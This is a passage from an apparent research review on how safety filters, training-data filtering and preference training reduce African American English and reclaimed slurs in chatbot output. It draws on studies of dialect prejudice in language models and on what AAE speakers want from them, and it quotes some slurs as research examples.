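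But if some Black users find a use of the n-word friendly and others want it gone, a general ban imposes the stricter view on all of them. One of the *IYKYK* interviewees said that removing a post might spare one person harm while harming the people who use the word among themselves. The case for a ban is stronger when text will reach strangers, who haven't chosen to see it, than when a user has asked for a story to read alone.

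In many cases, a filter doesn't need information about the speaker's identity. Dorn and colleagues' annotators were less likely to consider an outsider's post harmful when it quoted or discussed a slur, recalled an incident or responded to someone else's abuse. Identity is also irrelevant for slang such as *throw shade*, which doesn't insult a group whoever says it. When a filter blocks these uses, more accurate interpretation of the text could fix the error.

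Clues in the text can help identify insiders in some of the remaining cases. More than half of Dorn and colleagues' sentences clearly sounded as if an insider had written them. But that dataset came from tweets by non-binary people, and other text is harder to judge. When Veloso and colleagues asked volunteers whether an insider had written a sentence, their answers agreed only weakly with the main annotator's (0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement). A malicious user can also fake the clues.

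A system could try to infer whether the user belongs to the group a slur targets. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes an entry in Ferrando and colleagues' competition that used tweets and profiles to estimate how likely each author was to belong to the LGBTQ+ community, and used the estimate to help detect reclaimed slurs. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because it supports surveillance. Their objection seems even stronger for a chatbot, which would guess a user's sexuality just to decide whether to write a word.

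A developer could instead accept what users say about themselves and their purpose, unless something else in the conversation suggests abuse. Some people would lie, but a harasser can already type a slur, so a model that writes one adds little to the danger. It adds more if it writes a tailored insult or produces hundreds of messages, and a filter can look for those without knowing anyone's identity. This argument works fairly well for a poem or a line of dialogue, but less well when a user wants the chatbot itself to call them the n-word, because many people would find that offensive no matter who asked for it.

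### From judging posts to writing text

A toxicity classifier gives a text the same score whether a person or a model wrote it, so it makes the same errors when it filters a model's output. Suppose a model uses a reclaimed slur in 80 percent of its drafts for a gay writer's story. A guard passes every draft without the slur, and the application requests a new draft after each block. If the guard flags 52 percent of drafts with the slur, as the small Qwen3Guard did with the *HateCheck* sentences, the slur will appear in about 66 percent of the stories the writer receives. It will appear in none of them if the guard flags every use, as WildGuard did in the audit.

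Filtering a story doesn't necessarily make its English more standard. One of the *IYKYK* posts reads "I'm a big black b*tch and I love it!" (with the word spelled out). Perspective's score for it was 0.55 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if the author was an insider. Replacing the slur with *woman* removes the defiance but leaves the grammar unchanged and the style casual. The vocabulary becomes more respectable, which is only one part of what people mean by prestigious English.

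Who is speaking is less clear when a chatbot writes the text. A post has a human author who either belongs to the group or doesn't, but a chatbot answering in its own voice belongs to no community, so it can't reclaim a slur in the ordinary sense. When it drafts a toast for a lesbian user to give at a friend's wedding, the user is the speaker, and when it writes a scene between two drag queens, the characters are. The annotators in these studies judged posts by real or imagined people, so their answers can't settle how a chatbot should speak for itself.

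A chatbot's filter can also have more context than a program that classifies a single post. If its input includes the user's request for a scene between two drag queens, the filter has information about who is meant to be speaking and that the user wants the banter. Error rates measured on isolated posts may therefore overstate how often such a filter makes mistakes. However, Dorn and colleagues found that older models made little use of a plain statement about the author, so a filter may not use the context it has.

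Finally, a detector classifies posts that already exist, while a chatbot may never write the reclaimed slur. Veloso and colleagues cite Joshua Tint (2025), who found that language models gave more negative responses to prompts with queer slang than to heteronormative prompts. His finding concerns generated text, but he used artificial prompts with a small list of terms, and the result doesn't separate the effect of a filter from that of the model's training.

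## How much of the shift is due to the filter

A safety filter can only remove dialect that the model would otherwise have written. If a chatbot with every filter switched off still answers an African American English (AAE) message in Standard American English (SAE), a filter can't be the cause. AAE may have disappeared earlier, when developers cleaned the training data or trained the model toward answers that people prefer.

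Some of those earlier steps, such as deleting pages with swear words from the training data, are also safety measures, but "the filter" here means only filters applied during text generation.

### How little AAE reaches the model

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 large collections of mostly English text for AAE, using the dialect model that Sap and colleagues had applied to tweets. In collections meant for general training, between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents counted as AAE. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the figure was 0.0009 percent, or about one document in 110,000.

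Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers of AAE read a sample of documents from C4, the web collection that Welbl and colleagues also used. They found AAE features in only 23 to 45 percent of them, with the lowest share where the dialect model was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The readers thought about half of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some looked machine-written, and others were companies' social media posts imitating AAE. A model trained on C4 therefore learns some of its AAE from imitations.

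C4 also offers an on/off comparison, because it exists with and without the step that deletes every page containing a word from a block list:

| | Without the block list | With the block list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 7.6% |
| Documents classed as AAE | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37.2% |

The list removed AAE documents at about five times the overall rate. Although it contains only words, every AAE grammatical feature that Deas and colleagues counted became less frequent after the deletions. Dropping *is* or *are*, as in "he running", had been the most common feature and became much rarer. Deleting some of the text did little harm, since the native speakers judged the unfiltered documents stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to imitate more often than the filtered ones.

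Newer data filters use models instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them, including language, toxicity and quality filters, on equal numbers of AAE and SAE web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAE pages. The pages were not matched for content, and the comparison used average scores, which don't show how many pages a developer would delete. Most of the filters (11 of 16) scored transcripts of AAE conversations higher than AAE tweets and rap lyrics. This fits the earlier evidence that classifiers respond more to words than to grammar, because the transcripts have plenty of AAE grammar but little of the slang and spelling found online.

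Deas and colleagues did not train any models, so they could not measure how the missing text affects a model's writing. Welbl and colleagues' experiment suggests that it has an effect, because models trained on filtered C4 got worse at AAE faster than at white-aligned English. But even without the block list, only 0.11 percent of the documents in C4 would have been in AAE.

### What preference training rewards

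In a common version of preference training, developers first build a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives any new answer a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. In theory, this changes the probability P of each whole reply as follows:

new probability ∝ P × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward model's score, and β sets how closely the chatbot must stay to its earlier behavior. The formula has the same shape as the one for reweighting during decoding, so a reward model that scores AAE lower has much the same effect as a filter, except that nobody can switch the effect off afterward.

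In an invented example, a model writes 60 percent of its replies to some prompt in AAE. If the AAE replies score 0.5 lower than the SAE ones and β is 0.5, preference training cuts the AAE share to 36 percent. A filter as strong as the one in the GeDi example at ω = 10 would cut the share from 60 to 7 percent without that training, and from 36 to 3 percent after it. The same filter removes 53 percentage points in the first case and 33 in the second. Any estimate of the filter's share of the loss therefore applies only to one filter on one model.

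Real reward models do seem to penalize AAE, but how much is hard to say. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. It converted all the texts to AAE with 20 rules, ten for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. Every reward model scored the SAE replies higher on average. The models were also worse at picking the better reply in AAE, by 4 percentage points on average.

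All 17 still scored SAE replies above AAE ones when the prompt was in AAE, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). The preference was about as strong after SAE prompts, from 0.39 to 0.96. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to answer in SAE whichever dialect the user writes in.

The converted texts are a serious weakness, though. One reply, "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5", became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". A reward model may give this a low score because the sentence is garbled rather than because it is in AAE. AAE speakers who had checked the spelling rules on social media posts rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness.

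Mire and colleagues also tested reward models on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly AAE tweets with SAE versions. Six models favored SAE, nine favored AAE and two had no significant preference. This test has a problem too, because the tweets don't answer anything and the researchers had to leave the prompt blank. Still, if a bias against AAE itself explained the large effects on the converted texts, some of that bias should have appeared with real AAE.

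Five of the 17 "reward models" are chatbots that developers had trained on people's preferences without a separate scorer. For these, the score measures how much that training raised the probability the model gives a text. On the human-written pairs, four of the five scored AAE higher, so preference training had moved most of these chatbots toward AAE relative to SAE on whole tweets without a prompt. Five models are limited evidence, but they make it risky to assume that preference training always pushes toward SAE.

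### What chatbots write back

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, looked at finished replies. They sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English, with content such as travel tips or news of how the writer was doing. Two reviewers then counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and in the replies, and the table gives the averages of their counts:

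| Variety | Kept | Features in replies | Features in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 230 | 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 | 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 | 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 | 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 | 26 |
| African American | 3% | 2 | 63 |
| Scottish | 3% | 1 | 37 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1 | 40 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 1 | 51 |

The high figure for Standard British English is misleading, because nearly all the features that survived are also standard in American English. The share of texts that used British spelling fell by about 40 percentage points between messages and replies. Most of what survived from the other varieties was vocabulary, often a word that the model repeated from the message.

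A toxicity filter is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the messages were harmless and no filter treats *favour* as more toxic than *favor*. A model that learned mostly from American text and writes that way by default would produce all of these results. Fleisig and colleagues also found that models kept more features of varieties with more potential speakers, which suggests that the amount of training text matters. But AAE has tens of millions of speakers, and the models kept no more of its features than they did for Scottish English, so something besides the number of speakers must be reducing how many AAE features they keep.

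The 3 percent figure also overstates the loss. A person who gets a letter in Scottish English usually answers in their own dialect, and the instructions asked the model only to reply. Asking the model to match the writer's style is a fairer test. When Fleisig and colleagues did this, native speakers of the less prestigious varieties found that GPT-3.5's replies showed less understanding of the message and more stereotyping. GPT-4's replies showed better understanding but even more stereotyping. Both models could write in varieties other than SAE when asked, but they did it badly, and switching off a filter would not have fixed that.

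### What six newer models find likely

The July 2026 audit *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* examined how models continue a user's own text, a task where matching the user matters more. It covered six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Mistral, Phi, DeepSeek and Llama families. The researchers had Gemini translate 17,479 tweets by speakers of African American English (AAE) into Standard American English (SAE), cut each version in two, and measured the probability each model assigned to the AAE and SAE endings.

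All six models assigned a higher probability to SAE endings than to AAE endings, even after AAE openings. On a set of 2,000 pairs, the perplexity of AAE endings after AAE openings was 2.4 to 5.1 times that of SAE endings after SAE openings. GPT-2 medium had a ratio of about three on other tweets before Xu and colleagues detoxified it, so six years of progress don't seem to have closed the gap.

The audit also combines both kinds of opening into one bias score:

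bias = log [P(SAE ending) / P(AAE ending)] after the SAE opening + the same quantity after the AAE opening

A model that favors the matching dialect equally strongly in both cases scores 0, because the two terms cancel. All six models had positive scores. When the researchers grouped the tweets by AAE feature, every model scored highest on those with clause-level constructions, especially negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Scores were lower but still positive for tweets with habitual *be* or forms such as *finna*.

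Harris and colleagues found a different pattern in toxicity classifiers, which reacted strongly to swear words and hardly at all to differences in AAE grammar. If both results hold, they offer a rough way to tell the causes apart. The model probably standardized a reply that lost its double negatives but kept its swearing, while a filter probably changed one that lost only its swearing. Neither result is firm enough to diagnose a single reply, because the bias score isn't adjusted for length and the groups of tweets may differ in other ways.

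The translations also changed more than dialect. In one pair, the AAE ending was "When Im On Hold for less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp." The SAE version corrected spelling, punctuation and capitalization errors that are not features of AAE. In another pair, "bull ish" became "nonsense", which removed a mild swear word. Some of the measured preference for SAE is therefore a preference for tidy and polite text.

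### The puzzle of Gemma-3

The researchers also asked each model to choose the ending that best continued the opening. In this test, Gemma-3 looked like an exception, choosing the AAE ending after 63.4 percent of AAE openings. But in the later experiments on a remedy, which shifts the model's internal state toward AAE, the unmodified Gemma-3 chose it only 42.9 percent of the time. The table gives the share of AAE choices in both tests:

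| Model | After AAE openings, main test | After AAE openings, later test | After SAE openings, main test | After SAE openings, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 63.4% | 42.9% | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Mistral | 43.4% | 29.5% | 29.0% | 11.4% |
| Phi-4 | 40.1% | 39.3% | 20.9% | 10.9% |
| Phi-3 | 30.4% | 32.6% | 20.1% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.5% | 43.8% | 50.6% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1 | 44.6% | 41.3% | 39.0% | 11.4% |

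According to the audit, the figures aren't directly comparable because the later test used a separate part of the data. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The later test's margin of error is about 2 points, so two random samples of the same tweets should not differ by 20 points. A third set of 1,000 pairs gave 44.4 percent, close to the later figure.

Where the researchers cut the sentences can also change the results a great deal. Cutting at the midpoint or a random point raised Phi-4's AAE choices after AAE openings from 40 to about 60 percent, because the mismatched ending then often had missing or repeated words at the join. These errors make models choose the matching ending more often after both kinds of opening, so they don't fully explain why Gemma-3 chose AAE less often after both, by 21 and 17 points. The main and later tests may have run on different software,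 which could have contributed, but this is a guess.

Gemma-3 is therefore weak evidence that some current models keep AAE by default. It also had the highest bias score of the six, so its choices and its probabilities conflict. Its response to the opening was more consistent, as it chose AAE 26 to 30 percentage points more often after AAE openings than after SAE ones in both tests. Most of the other models also chose AAE more often after an AAE opening, but still not in a majority of cases.

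All six models had been through instruction training, and the audit didn't test their earlier versions, so its results don't show how much of the preference came from the raw text and how much from later training, some of which may have been for safety.

### Whether dialect triggers refusals

If safety training taught models to treat AAE itself as a warning sign, they should refuse more requests written in AAE. For AAE, the figures in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) don't support the paper's claim of the reverse effect, a "dialect jailbreak" in which dialect lowers refusals to almost zero.

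They gave two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. Some prompts stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave the instruction in AAE or Singlish (Singaporean English) without stating one, and a control used plain English. Qwen never refused. These are Gemma's results, out of 2,201 prompts of each kind:

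| Prompt | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English, no identity | 100 | 4.5% |
| Instruction in AAE | 119 | 5.4% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 18 | 0.8% |
| States that the user is white | 455 | 20.7% |
| States that the user is Black | 637 | 28.9% |
| States that the user is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% |

The AAE instruction produced far fewer refusals than a statement that the user was Black, but slightly more than plain English. The claimed drop appears because Haq and Saldías grouped the plain-English control with the two dialects as "implicit" and compared that group with the stated identities. The drop therefore comes from leaving out the biography rather than from writing in AAE.

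Their regression, which accounts for some sentences being harder to complete than others, supports the same conclusion. On gender prompts, stating that the user is Black multiplies the odds of refusal by 8.01 compared with stating that the user is white. Using dialect instead of the statement multiplies the odds by a further 0.23, so the odds for AAE are 8.01 × 0.23, or about 1.8, times those for plain English. The same calculation gives about 1.7 for politics, 1.0 for race and 2.5 for religion, so AAE does not lower the estimated odds of refusal on any of the four topics. In the raw counts, though, the gap is only 19 refusals in 2,201, which could easily be chance. Singlish did reduce refusals, and the study offers no firm explanation for the difference between the two dialects.

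Only 38 of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals were outright refusals on policy grounds, and three of those followed the AAE instruction. In the rest, the model typically asked for the full prompt, which is a reasonable response to an incomplete sentence such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". The model gave these soft refusals to 28.6 percent of the prompts that stated the user was Black, 5.3 percent of those with the AAE instruction and 4.3 percent of those in plain English.

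The only AAE in the prompt was a single instruction, which Haq and Saldías wrote with help from a language model. It includes the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which no AAE speaker would write, and the sentence to complete stayed in standard English. The study is therefore modest evidence that a few dialect markers don't make one model refuse much more often, but it can't rule out a penalty for longer or more natural AAE. Haq and Saldías also ran both models without an added guard, so a biased guard could still block AAE that a model would otherwise have written.

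### What is left for the filter

The audit allows a rough upper limit on the filter's share of the loss. Suppose a user wants every continuation in their own AAE. In the later test, the six unfiltered models chose AAE after 30 to 44 percent of AAE openings, so 56 to 70 percent of the continuations were already in SAE. A filter that removed all the remaining AAE would cause at most 44 percent of the total loss, and a milder one would cause less. The limit is rough because the models chose between two endings rather than writing freely. In replies like those in Fleisig and colleagues' study, where two of 63 AAE features remained, a filter would have almost nothing to remove.

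The model's own habits are probably the main cause of the shift in grammar. The filter may matter more for swear words and reclaimed slurs, because classifiers and guard models react strongly to them. If a model would otherwise use these words, the filter could easily be the main reason they are missing from its output. But safety-trained models may avoid such words on their own, and none of the evidence on models' dialect preferences shows how often they do.

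The filter's share of the shift could also grow as models improve. If a model wrote AAE in 90 percent of the cases where users wanted it, a biased filter would have far more AAE to remove than it does with today's models. Improving only the model could therefore help AAE speakers less than they expect.

None of these five studies tests a current model in both AAE and SAE, with and without an added safety filter, the way Xu and colleagues tested GPT-2 medium. The evidence therefore supports an upper limit on the filter's share of the shift, but not an estimate.

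## What dialect prejudice does, and what speakers want from a model

Standardizing a person's English can harm or help them, depending on who will read the text and whether they asked for the change. Replacing *finna* with *about to* in a text to a friend takes away some of the writer's voice, but the same change in a job application might help, because many readers think less of people who write in African American English (AAE).

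### One speaker, two varieties

Linguists measure this prejudice with the matched-guise method. The psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues introduced it in 1960 with bilingual speakers in Montreal, who each recorded the same passage in French and in English. Listeners rated every voice for traits such as intelligence and kindness, without knowing that they were hearing each speaker twice. The speaker and the content stayed the same, so any difference in the ratings had to come from the language or from how the speaker performed it. Both English-speaking and French-speaking listeners rated the English recordings more favorably on many traits. People can therefore look down on their own speech, as others do.

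Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, used a similar design with landlords, who received phone calls in standard and non-standard dialects about housing and discriminated on the basis of the call alone. In another experiment, listeners could identify a dialect from the word "hello". Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, summarize the housing result as showing that callers who sounded Black or Chicano were less likely to get an appointment in mostly white areas than in mostly Black or Mexican American ones. Written text has no accent, so this result is only indirect evidence about AAE in writing.

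Hofmann and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a Black speaker gave an alibi in AAE and in Standard American English (SAE). Listeners judged the speaker to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE.

*Language and Linguistics on Trial* (2016), by the linguists John Rickford and Sharese King, examines the testimony of Rachel Jeantel, who was on the phone with Trayvon Martin shortly before George Zimmerman shot him. Jeantel testified in AAE for hours at Zimmerman's 2013 trial, and Rickford and King show that her speech followed the variety's regular rules. The jury largely disregarded her testimony, and one juror said afterward that she was hard to understand and not credible. We can't know from one trial what the jury would have done if she had spoken SAE, but the case shows how much can depend on whether listeners understand a dialect.

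Teachers often advise students to keep AAE for home and to use standard English where it is "appropriate". In *Undoing Appropriateness*, Nelson Flores and Jonathan Rosa (2015) argue that appropriateness depends on who is speaking and is not a property of the words, because listeners can hear faults in a Black or Latino student's English that they would overlook in a white student's. If so, learning standard English doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. Flores and Rosa draw on examples from American schools and don't measure how often listeners judge students this way. The alibi experiment suggests that standard English can still help a Black speaker, even if it doesn't remove the prejudice.

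### What models associate with AAE

Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise method to language models. Without mentioning race, they put a tweet in AAE, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", into a prompt like "a person who says … tends to be". They recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word, then did the same with an SAE version of the tweet.

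For matched texts, the strength of an association is the average of a log ratio over all the pairs:

association = average of log [P(adjective | AAE text) / P(adjective | SAE text)]

Suppose a model gives *lazy* a probability of 0.002 after an AAE tweet and 0.001 after its SAE version (the figures are invented). The score is the log of the ratio, log 2 or about 0.69, and because it is positive, the model associates *lazy* with AAE. Equal probabilities would give a score of 0. *Lazy* is improbable after both tweets, so a positive score doesn't mean that the word is likely.

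The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which American students picked the words they thought best described various ethnic groups. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly associated with AAE included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. All three were also among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951.

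Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes about AAE speakers are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven, though, because the students described a named group, while the models completed sentences about the writers of particular tweets. People who read the same tweets might also have chosen harsher words for the writers than for the named group.

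The contrast within the models is more convincing. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. The table gives the average favorability of the top adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains AAE, without naming a group | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The model with feedback training was far more positive than the model without it about African Americans when prompts named them, but not detectably more positive about people who write in African American English. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. It does show that a developer who tests only prompts that name a group could miss a prejudice against the group's dialect.

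Larger models were better at predicting AAE text, but they had stronger negative associations with it. So a model that writes better AAE may still link it to bad character.

Hofmann and colleagues examined eight AAE features separately, including habitual *be*, *finna* and the missing *is* or *are*, and found that each was enough to trigger the stereotypes. In Harris and colleagues' tests of toxicity classifiers, by contrast, differences in AAE grammar hardly mattered. Guard models are language models, and the language models that Hofmann and colleagues tested linked AAE to adjectives such as *rude* and *aggressive*, so a guard model could react to grammar that an older classifier would ignore. The study didn't include guard models, so this possibility would need to be tested.

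### Jobs and trials

Hofmann and colleagues used the same method to measure decisions by replacing the adjectives with occupations. Overall, the models associated jobs less strongly with AAE than with SAE. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs least associated with AAE, while cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian were among the most. How strongly a job was associated with AAE accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in occupational prestige.

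In a made-up criminal trial, the only evidence was a text written by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1 percent when it was in SAE. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7 percent of AAE cases and 22.8 percent of SAE cases.

The figures are evidence that dialect alone can shift a model's decision, and the shift went the same way in nearly every model tested. They can't predict what would happen in a real trial, because no court decides cases from an unrelated tweet, and a model that convicts most defendants on that basis is unfit for the task in any dialect.

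### Comparing two texts at once

An employer who uses a model to rank applicants may have it compare several texts at once. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether this makes the prejudice worse. They had three models rate 2,019 AAE tweets and their SAE versions on 12 traits, from 1 (absent) to 5 (strong). In one condition the model rated each tweet separately, and in the other it rated both versions in the same prompt. These are some of the average ratings from the side-by-side condition, with SAE first and AAE second:

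| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Politeness | 3.75 / 3.15 | 3.26 / 2.64 | 2.83 / 2.26 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |

Kondapally and colleagues measured the gaps with Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired ratings divided by how much those differences vary (0.8 is large). When the models rated tweets separately, SAE scored higher on articulation, with d between 0.59 and 0.69. When they rated tweets side by side, DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes were 52 percent larger on average, and most of the gaps also grew for the other two models.

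The result may not hold for all models. In other versions of Llama, side-by-side comparison did not consistently increase the bias. Llama 3.1 8B also refused to rate about 40 percent of the tweets presented separately but only 11 percent of the pairs, so its two sets of results cover different tweets.

Some of the gap probably reflects spelling. One AAE tweet in the study begins "He up stairs right now" and ends "nite nite". The SAE version adds the missing *is* but also corrects "up stairs", "its" and "nite nite". A model gave the two versions the same scores for intelligence and politeness, but rated the AAE version 5 for incoherence and the SAE version 2. Such corrections are easier to notice when the versions appear side by side. Hofmann and colleagues, who used tweets from the same collection, found that noisy spelling couldn't adequately explain the stereotypes in their own experiment,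 but they did not test side-by-side ratings.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried labeling each tweet as AAE or SAE. This widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini when they rated the tweets side by side. A similar label made Sap and colleagues' human raters more lenient, but those raters had also read guidance on AAE words, which the models did not get.

The researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the scores it had given the SAE version. This reduced the gap between the two dialects' scores on several traits when the model rated tweets separately. When it rated the two versions side by side, the gap shrank on four traits and grew on the other eight.

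The comparison matters most for safety filters when a language model chooses between drafts. A ranking filter that scores each draft separately resembles the separate condition, while a filter that shows a model two drafts and asks which is more polite resembles the side-by-side condition and might favor SAE more strongly.

### Race or prestige?

AAE is both a Black variety and a low-prestige one, so comparing it only with SAE can't show whether a model responds to race or prestige. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that adds Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Nigerian Standard English is the formal variety of a Black-majority country, while many people look down on Pidgin. If a model penalized Pidgin and AAE but not Nigerian Standard English, prestige would be the better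 explanation. If it penalized all three, the cause could be race or nationality.

Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties. They tested ten open models on choosing a tenant, accepting a neighbor and selecting a roommate, which produced more than half a million scores. They found that models can associate the varieties with different stereotypes.

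Other evidence suggests that race and prestige both matter. Hofmann and colleagues ran their test on Appalachian English, a stigmatized variety with many white speakers, and concluded that a general dislike of dialect could not adequately explain the stereotypes about AAE. But prejudice against Black Americans can't explain the results of a 2025 study by Minh Duc Bui and others, cited by Kondapally and colleagues, in which models also described speakers of German dialects more negatively than speakers of Standard German.

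### When people want a model to use AAE

Prejudice against AAE is a reason not to remove it as if it were a fault, but it doesn't follow that AAE speakers want chatbots to use it. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about settings such as a work assistant, a customer-service bot, email completion and text-message completion. For each setting, participants could choose SAE always, AAE always, automatic matching of the user's dialect, a switch the user controls, or no preference.

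Most answers favored either SAE or a switch. Participants leaned toward SAE for email and other formal uses and were more open to AAE in casual ones. Automatic matching was more popular for text messages than for other uses, which makes sense because the model is finishing a sentence the user is writing to someone they know. The survey recruited people who were familiar with AAE, and most had attended college, so it may not represent all AAE speakers.

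A switch that lets users turn on African American English (AAE) works only if the rest of the system doesn't counteract it. If a filter still lowers the probability of AAE words, the user may get something between AAE and standard English, with no explanation.

The same team had 228 Black Americans judge how well models write AAE. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral continued passages from interviews with AAE speakers and from AAE tweets. Annotators who didn't know whether a person or a model had written a continuation then rated statements about it from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the averages:

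| Writer | Has AAE features (interviews) | Sounds like mockery (interviews) | Sounds like mockery (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speaker or author | 0.18 | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | −0.46 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | −0.74 | −0.20 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the human text and generally not mocking, but the averages support a more cautious reading. Annotators found more AAE features in the models' text than in real interviews, which could mean the models exaggerated. In all six comparisons, the models' continuations were also rated closer to mockery than the original text. Only Llama 3's result on tweets was statistically significant, but with about 120 ratings per group, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

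Each prompt also included samples of real AAE. Without them, all three models sometimes ignored the instruction, refused or went off topic. The study is good evidence that models can produce acceptable AAE under favorable conditions, but not that an ordinary user who asks for it will get it.

### What correction costs the writer

In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed 13 Black Americans who already used writing tools. Each participant spent three minutes writing gossip as if texting a best friend. They discussed how Google Docs marked the text, and an interviewer then had ChatGPT continue the story in the same tone. Ten of the 13 had at least a bachelor's degree. The study can identify kinds of harm but not how common they are. Most complaints were about autocorrect and spelling checkers rather than safety filters.

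The best-measured harm is that models serve speakers of African American English (AAE) worse. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* tested six models on 346 pairs of texts and found that they were worse at both interpreting and producing AAE than mainstream English. When given a standard English sentence in which the writer says their head is gone and "that's the only thing working", ChatGPT produced a version that ended with "the only thing keepin' me going", which looks like AAE but changes the meaning. A model that misunderstands AAE causes what the paper calls allocational harm, because AAE speakers get less benefit from it, and a model that produces a caricature of AAE causes representational harm, because it portrays them in a degrading way. The study compared models without isolating the effect of safety filters, so it can't show how much filters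 add to either harm.

Users report having to rewrite text, but these studies did not measure how long it takes. One participant in Basoah and colleagues' interviews had to go back and restore the slang that autocorrect had changed in her texts to friends. Another had tried to train her phone to accept her words, but it kept changing them. A safety filter could create more work than autocorrect, because when it changes what a model writes, the user has no original wording to restore. The user would have to rewrite the line or keep prompting.

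Fleisig and colleagues partly measured loss of voice by counting the AAE features that survived in GPT-3.5's replies. Few did, but a reply doesn't have to be in the user's voice. The interviews address the problem more directly. One man wanted ChatGPT to write a conversation between himself and someone else, and it began with "Hey, dude". He corrected it several times, but the dialogue still didn't sound like people he knew. Sunday-dinner dialogue in a novel could have the same problem. We can't tell from his experience whether a filter or the model itself was responsible.

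The same participant worried that children would learn from AI that there is only one way to speak. The interviews can't test this prediction, which is about cultural change over many years. It is plausible if people write more of their text with tools that all favor one variety, but AAE has long survived in schools and workplaces that favored SAE.

Correction can also suggest that a variety is improper. Participants described feeling self-conscious or excluded when a program underlined their names or words in red, even when they knew the spelling was right. One said that such tools make Black people feel they "don't know how to talk properly". Basoah and colleagues also cite research by Wenzel and others on voice technology, in which Black participants reported lower self-esteem and more self-consciousness. The feeling is well documented among the people studied, but its link to safety filters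 is an inference.

A filter that blocked a harmless sentence in AAE and warned about offensive language would insult users much more plainly than a red underline does. A silent substitution may not insult anyone, because users can easily miss it.

### The case for standard English

AAE speakers may prefer a chatbot that uses SAE. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested this with 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details in them. For one video, they could accept suggestions from an agent that used SAE, and for the other, from an agent that used their own variety. The numbers in the table are effect sizes:

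| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted more suggestions | From the SAE agent (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Trusted more | SAE agent (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Found more satisfying | SAE agent (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Found less frustrating | SAE agent (0.21) | SAE agent (0.25) |
| Felt more connected to | No clear difference | Slang agent (0.23) |
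| Preferred overall | SAE agent (0.44) | No clear preference |

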